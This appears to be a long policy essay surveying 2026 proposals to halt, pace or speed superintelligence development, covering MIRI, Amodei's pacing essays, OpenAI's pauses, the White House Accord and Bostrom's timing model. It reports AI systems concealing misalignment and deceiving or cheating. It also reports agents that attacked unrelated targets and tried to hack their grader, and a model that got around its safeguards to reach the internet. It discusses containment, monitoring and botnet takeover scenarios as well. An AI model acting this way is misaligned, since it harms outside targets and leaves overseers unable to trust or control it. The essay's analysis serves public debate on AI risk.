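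MIRI thinks this matters little, because an AI can give its developers the answers they want on an ethics test without sharing their values, just as a trained tiger can learn not to bite without caring whether its trainer lives. You also can't find out whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Kokotajlo likewise told Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI might realise it was misaligned and conceal this until it no longer had to. Developers who rely on fixing faults as they appear would miss a fault concealed in this way.

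Good behavior from a system too weak to hide bad motives is real evidence about that system, but much weaker evidence about a successor that has had far more reinforcement learning and can tell when it is being tested. How reassuring present models' good behavior is also depends on how closely a superintelligence would have to share human values. It would be encouraging if a rough match were enough, but hardly so if small differences became lethal at high levels of capability.

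A commenter on the copy of *The Problem* posted to the forum LessWrong argued that three years of working with near-human AI, before anything clearly superhuman arrived, would make a takeover look about three times less likely. Another doubted that anyone could model such a period with much confidence. If the first commenter is right and MIRI's estimate of 90 percent is otherwise sound, the risk would still be 30 percent, and many people would still want to stop.

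### An argument that does not need near-certainty

Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, says that a "slightly weaker version" of his view has become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. This weaker claim is enough to support a different argument for stopping. Superintelligence has a substantial chance of causing an irreversible loss, the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, and nobody knows a reliable way to make superintelligence safe. Developers should therefore stop until this changes.

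One argument for stopping is that a mistaken pause would be easier to reverse than a mistaken decision to continue. Barrett and colleagues point out that a country that halted development could later restart it. It would have forgone medical and economic benefits in the meantime, and perhaps fallen behind countries that continued. A country that continued could also change its mind, but only if no fatal catastrophe had happened first. Some harm from a mistaken pause would be permanent, because people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Supporters of stopping think that loss is much smaller than the loss of everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later.

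The argument from consent is that people should have a say in whether to take a gamble that could kill them. A patient like the one in Baron and Hershey's experiment can normally refuse an operation with an 8 percent death rate, even if it is a good bet. With AI, the leaders of a few companies are accepting a comparable or larger risk for about eight billion people, most of whom have no say. The American campaign group Irreplaceable, which called a national walkout for 20 October 2026, demanded on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI* that "the people", not technology executives, decide the future of AI.

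Nobody could obtain every individual's consent, and requiring it would block almost any public project, including roads. A pause would also burden people who had not agreed to it. The argument is more plausible if it requires collective consent, given through elected governments and agreements among them. The present race would then be wrong, but building superintelligence would be permissible if the public understood the danger and chose to accept it.

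Critics may object that the same reasoning might have stopped aviation or nuclear power, since few inventors could have shown in advance that their inventions would never cause a disaster. Barrett and colleagues' work suggests a reply. Licensing authorities regularly approve aircraft and power stations that do not exist yet, because designers can show from earlier machines and established theory that the risk is very small. Asking AI companies for similar evidence would hold them to a normal standard, although they could not meet it at present. Even the worst air crash also leaves most people alive to learn from it, while an AI disaster might not.

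The reply works only if the danger is well above trivial. Anyone can imagine a tiny chance that some experiment will end the world, and a rule against every such chance would make science impossible. The weaker argument needs a risk that serious people would refuse to accept in any other industry, though it need not be as high as 90 percent.

### Who wants to stop, and what they would stop

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and the public supports it. These conditions closely match two arguments for stopping now, that no one has a method for making superintelligence safe and that the public hasn't consented to it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Prince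 Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They could support the statement without agreeing on how likely extinction was or on most other issues.

PauseAI would halt more than this, since its conditional pause covers every model more capable than today's. Its membership is smaller and more committed. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), a German newspaper article on why so few people protest about AI, describes the activist Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics for the cause. Schmidt explains his worry with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who brings a broom to life and cannot make it stop.

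PauseAI has also joined broader alliances. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside teachers' and actors' unions and an association of Christian leaders. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous systems until companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe.

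Dan Hendrycks reached the same position while working much more closely with the industry. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and had advised several AI companies on safety until hours before he spoke at a New York conference in November 2026. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, developers could keep selling access to existing models and training narrow ones, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They would use the pause to make their models more reliable and secure and to help protect critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who sat on the same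 panel, objected that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants to pause advances in frontier algorithms until alignment and security are ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his reasons for not waiting until the danger is clearer. If a company built a very powerful system and only then held it back, spies might steal the system or the techniques for making it. Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessments would reveal trouble in time once AI was rapidly improving itself. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

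None of these proposals would switch off the AI people already use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers wrote, would preserve access to current, safe applications.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to stop first and negotiate afterwards. In the plan described in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. They would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while their government looked for ways to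 slow China down. Lifland thinks a slowdown in one country would not be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the agreement the group hopes for in a long scenario presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin".

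Kokotajlo described four principles to Rodriguez and Cox. Countries would prevent an intelligence explosion and let AI improve at a steadier pace. Axios' *First look* reports that developers would publish all their research except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other companies and countries would be able to catch up, so that no small group controlled the most powerful systems. The arrangement would also be reversible. If it broke down, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, because otherwise the race might restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

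In the scenario, AI matches the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and development pauses at that level. Researchers use these systems to help solve alignment, and the pause can continue indefinitely if they fail. The economy still roughly doubles every year during the pause, and by 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs.

MIRI would be more cautious. It thinks using unaligned AIs to align their successors is unsound. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks a huge number of fast AIs doing research might solve the problem in a few years if they were aligned, but he doubts that even a decade would be enough without their help. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, some readers preferred a halt of more than 25 years, and one of the scenario's authors granted that this "might even be better".

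Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments followed the plan. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and defends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Someone who wants to stop mainly because nobody consented to the risk could not accept it on the experts' word alone. The public would have to agree, and if they refused, the pause at expert level would have to continue.

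## The case for slowing down without stopping

Many of the people who build frontier AI now think its present speed is reckless but do not want to halt it. They would keep training new models, but more slowly, and spend the extra time on safety. The slowdown they want can be mild. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Ball says that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". That would still be a slowdown if AI is about to speed up its own development, because progress would otherwise be faster still.

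### Why Amodei changed his mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest argument for this position (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons for wanting a slower pace. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. If nobody restrained this process, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

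His other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. Without being asked, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and they tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable, equally misaligned group could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents, so he asked every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

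Amodei's botnet forecast is based on worry rather than calculation, but people will know by September 2027 whether anything like it happened. If nothing did, he could have been wrong, or companies could have improved their safeguards.

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Today's models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these faults directly, which he thinks they could not usefully do in 2023.

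In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up; his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In his view, the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it is not a fixed probability.

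Here he disagrees with MIRI, which thinks that nobody has a method of making superintelligence safe, however careful the developers are. On MIRI's view, a slower race mostly postpones the disaster. If Amodei is right, a long halt would lead to deaths and gain little that careful work could not have achieved anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this crucial point instead of arguing for it. Experience with AI systems so far doesn't settle it, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

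Amodei's rejection of a pause is slightly at odds with Anthropic's own call in June for a global agreement to pause or at least slow down (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company can consistently want the world to be able to pause and think it should not do so yet. But it is odd to call a pause "infeasible" when Anthropic was asking governments to make one feasible.

### The plan for a slower race

The September essay proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order.

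The first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic took this step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. The rest of the plan depends on these evaluators, because rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise to go slowly if nobody can check it.

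Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some useful agreements would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals, so they would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its export controls on China, a point Amodei repeated when he summarised the plan in November.

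The November essay turns this into an outline for American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models and could block both releases and internal training.
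3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A company could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Unlike limits on deployment, the first two principles would cover models that a company keeps for its own use. The fifth could go much further than the word "pacing" suggests, because it would become a conditional pause if regulators set a threshold just above today's models and no company could meet the safety requirement.

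Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. Companies would remain liable for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, strongly agrees with both points.

### The waiting period

The fourth principle, the most novel, addresses a difficulty in limiting recursive self-improvement. Companies have used AI for years to make their chips run more efficiently and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its own successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and he thinks no company should let it. A rule against using AI in AI research would forbid much ordinary programming, but if the rule covered only full self-improvement, it might not apply until it was too late.

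The proposed law would make a company wait before using a new model to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion of an initial wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. This would give evaluators time to find faults in the model before it could pass them on.

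Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. It would only partly slow research, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the total delay at about four months. Somebody would also have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a company might try to avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

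### What the companies have done

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. According to Parekh, it may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, and Amodei describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

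Some of the other measures may matter more. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. They included several senior leaders. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

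Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause set Anthropic back at all. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, so a good deal of capability work could continue during a pause in pretraining. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

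The 14-day wait is easier to judge, because it falls far short of Amodei's own recommendation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of what investors would tolerate.

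OpenAI's pauses came after things had gone wrong. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It paused again after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

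OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, and each model needs one review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

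These pauses show at least that a leading company can stop for a week or two. They are little evidence that it could stop for longer, because a company that stops for eleven days is unlikely to lose much ground to its rivals.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the new term instead.

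*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company that trains frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and prevent the models from unintentionally hacking systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

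The accord does not limit how quickly a company may improve its models. It also sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, he also spoke of an oversight committee of about ten people, and the accord's text allows for the steps to be made law later.

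The signatories and their allies read the accord differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings would at least have a route to the board, but a board that ignored them would risk only embarrassment.

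### A plan that suits the market leader

Amodei's critics suspect that he wants rules his company can easily meet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was beating OpenAI commercially when he made them. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leader stay ahead. Karpf also observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic sold its shares in November, but Altman said OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could make "confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime. Other sceptics doubted that the alarm was justified. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

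A proposal can serve the interests of the person who makes it and still be right, so the details matter more than the motive. Karpf's best point is that evaluators invited by an AI company lack the power of bank supervisors, who are backed by a government that places them inside banks and can impose heavy fines. If the evaluators earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will be tempted to apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the company will probably be paying them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR's October assessment lends this some support, since Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

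Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Even the September essay proposed that governments make evaluators compulsory, and the November essay, published after Karpf's article, would let public agencies block training. The waiting period would also most constrain whichever company had just trained the strongest model. If Congress passed all this, Anthropic would lose much of its freedom. Until then, it can keep the voluntary measures that suit it and drop the rest.

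### Who should set the pace

Even a company with good motives may have no right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, starts from how little changed when the companies' leaders agreed. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman had endorsed it and promised to give evaluators the same access, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but the race continued.

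Landemore and Tang think each competitor would prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead, but only if it could trust the others to slow down too. That trust requires a way to check compliance and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators who are chosen by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of both the companies and national governments.

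Such an assembly would come closer than Amodei's plan to meeting the objection that nobody asked the public. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and that a slower pace would leave more time for debate, but his plan would leave the decisions to companies, American legislators and the agencies they empower. That is a reasonable way to get Americans' consent, but not the consent of people elsewhere who would share the danger.

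However, an assembly could not inspect data centres or punish a company by itself. It would need inspectors to provide reliable information and governments to act on its conclusions. The assembly might also decide that pacing was not enough and vote for a halt, or decide that the benefits of AI justified going faster. People who propose an assembly because they want a particular speed should be prepared for it to choose a different one.

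### Racing to the top

The hardest charge for Amodei to answer is that someone who believes the race is this dangerous should leave it. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared frontier development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, and thought the driver should stop instead. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85. If Anthropic were to lose control of its models after six more generations, a 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 extra days, even if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström also thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and he objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors do too.

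Amodei replies that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic can show that responsible practices are possible and put pressure on competitors to copy them. He calls this the "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, for example, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and that customers and the press can have a similar effect.

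There is some evidence for this. OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators almost at once, and the White House Accord asked all six companies to accept outside auditors. But these practices are fairly easy for a company to copy, whereas a company that refuses to copy a slowdown gains ground. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. Anthropic's example might persuade rivals to hire auditors without persuading them to slow down, which is presumably why Amodei now wants a law.

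Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore races partly to influence the race. Mowshowitz thinks this influence doesn't justify racing if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can influence its competitors from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does this but says it doesn't always.

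Whether the bargain is a bad one depends on what would happen if Anthropic left. One reader of StanislavKrym's post imagined that superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic built it quickly, but only 60 percent if another company did. If Anthropic had an even chance of building it first, staying in the race would give a 70 percent chance of a good result. Leaving would give 60 percent if nothing else changed, but something else probably would. The remaining companies would face one fewer competitor, and the public might take the danger more seriously if a company worth more than a trillion dollars gave up its main business over it. If these changes raised the chance of a good result without Anthropic by more than ten points, Anthropic should leave.

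Nobody knows these figures, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to overestimate the gap between itself and its rivals. Some people who once trusted the company no longer see much of a gap. Nolan reports that days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Because of his essays, Amodei won't be able to plead ignorance later. His defence against a charge of folly has to be that leaving the race would have made things worse. So far he has offered much better evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals' safety practices than that it slows them down.

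## The case that delay would be the greater regret

Most people who want to pause or slow AI accept that waiting would do some harm but think it is justified. Others think the harm would be so great that later generations would regret a long delay more than the race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument for this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper surprised many readers because his earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), helped persuade people that AI might cause human extinction. He still takes that danger seriously, but he now compares it with the danger of going without superintelligence.

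### Risky surgery

Kokotajlo says that even his own cautious plan would mean playing Russian roulette with everyone. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who decline to build superintelligence will still die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will probably die within decades.

Bostrom imagines a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. Without it, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying in the meantime. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position because he hopes that superintelligence could cure the diseases of old age and restore people's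 youth.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. In rich countries, a healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 / 0.0007). Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

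(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33 percent. That is still far above the 10 percent risk that many supporters of a halt consider intolerable.

Life expectancy, however, is a poor guide to what people would choose. With a 97 percent risk of death, the gamble leaves a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life, an average of 42. Hardly anyone would accept almost certain death to raise their average from 40 to 42. When readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised this objection on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He had only wanted to answer critics of AI who assume that a dangerous launch must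 lower life expectancy.

### How long to wait

In practice, people can also launch AI later. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people will die before they can benefit. A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows how to balance the added safety against those deaths.

Let P be the chance that a launch would kill everyone. Suppose that safety research reduces P at a rate k per year, and that people die of other causes at a rate m per year. To keep things simple, ignore the years people live before the launch and any deaths after a successful one. The chance that someone alive today lives until a launch at time t and then survives it is

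e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

Waiting raises the second factor and lowers the first. It is worth waiting longer as long as

kP / (1 − P) > m.

Suppose P starts at 20 percent, k is 20 percent, and m is 2.5 percent, the constant death rate that would give people 40 more years on average. The left side starts at 5 percent, twice the death rate, so waiting is better. As research makes AI safer, the left side falls, reaching 2.5 percent after about three years, when P is about 11 percent. Bostrom's full formula, which includes the years and deaths this calculation ignores, gives 3.1 years.

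This calculation assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the value of possible future lives. Since there could be a vast number of these, the main risk of waiting is then that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, we can replace m with 0.1 percent, and the best wait becomes about 18 years.

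| Years until launch | Risk from the launch | Chance that a person alive today survives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 11% | 83% | 89% |
| 10 | 3% | 76% | 96% |
| 18 | 0.5% | 63% | 98% |

The last two columns use the same forecasts about AI. Waiting 18 years instead of three would greatly improve humanity's chances but considerably reduce those of people alive today. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a long pause because one gives far more weight to future generations. But whether to wait also depends on the facts. If research did nothing to reduce the risk, waiting would be pointless on either view. At a 20 percent risk with research going this well, both views favor some delay.

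The three-year figure also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, when most people are still young enough to wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. With m at 0.75 percent, the best wait is about eight and a half years, or somewhat less if we allow for today's population growing older. Someone who cares only about people alive now could therefore support a fairly long pause.

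### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom also varies how quickly research makes AI safer. An early launch is favored both when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because researchers finish soon. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay in his basic model is zero when research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, 9.4 years when it removes 10 percent, and 1.7 years when it removes 90 percent.

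He then changes the assumption about how people value the years they might gain. The table shows the best delay under each set of assumptions if research removes 10 percent of the risk each year.

| What Bostrom's model counts | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
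| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting usually favors waiting because it gives less weight to later years, which makes distant centuries of life less tempting. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting can favor speed, because an impatient person wants that better life to begin soon. The prospect of a better life shortens the wait only up to a point, since even if life became 10,000 times better, people would still want to improve their chances of reaching it.

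The last row allows for caution. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Yet the caution he assumes, based on health economics research, is mild. Someone with those preferences would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining years. If people are more cautious than this, they should want to wait longer. Under the last row's assumptions, an initial risk of 50 percent would have fallen to about 21 percent by the best time to launch, still above the 15 percent Kokotajlo expects under his plan.

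The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier one. A society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members would then have a reason to hurry. Many people over 70 disagree with the objection that they have already had a full life. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

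### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom favors a pause in many cases, but only after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything a person can. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because developers could then study the real system and use it to help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for a few months, then 25 percent for the following year, then more slowly. If a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best plan is to build AGI, then wait about nine months before deploying it widely.

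If people could also reach AGI sooner, doing so is often better in Bostrom's model. In the same scenario, the ideal would be to have AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on his assumption that researchers will learn much more once they have the finished system.

Bostrom's argument also depends on being able to slow down at the end. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because this requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes the leaders are only a few months apart, so one company acting alone might not manage even nine months. For a longer pause, competitors would need an agreement, and it would be safer to have one ready before anyone built AGI. Someone persuaded by Bostrom therefore has a good reason to want the tools that *Pacing the Frontier*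 asks for.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If governments paused too early, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programs, with less public oversight. Computing power and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability afterwards. One reader replied that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a serious one would also cover chips and algorithms. That is fair, but governments have to judge the pause they are likely to get, which may well be flawed.

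The worst possibility on Bostrom's list is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI's recent progress depends on heavy investment, which would be hard to restart once it stopped. It argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

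Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thinks the risk of stopping for an extremely long time is low. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it.

The timing example suggests how likely a permanent halt would have to be to outweigh the benefit of waiting. On the impersonal view, an 18-year wait raises humanity's chances from 80 to nearly 98 percent. Even on the very pessimistic assumption that giving up superintelligence forever would be as bad as extinction, the long wait would be better than an immediate launch unless it had more than about an 18 percent chance of becoming permanent. If the alternative were a three-year wait, the limit would be about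 9 percent. People who care mainly about future generations should therefore take the danger of a permanent ban seriously, but a ban would have to be fairly likely to justify rushing.

### The wider camp

Some people oppose delay much more strongly than Bostrom does. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths that the technology could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". His firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain from faster development.

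Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* debated a milder version of Andreessen's charge. One argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who then die, just as a gunman would by forcing a surgeon to stop operating. Another replied that the disease kills these patients, and that a delayed cure is only a benefit they did not receive. The distinction may affect how harshly later generations blame people for a pause, but it matters less in judging whether the pause was a folly. A policy that needlessly let millions of people die would be a terrible choice even if it didn't count as killing them.

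Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote the MIRI critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argued that full automation will come whether or not anyone wants it, and that the benefits justify bringing it forward. If they are right that nobody can prevent it, a pause could not turn into a permanent ban, but people would miss the benefits while it lasted.

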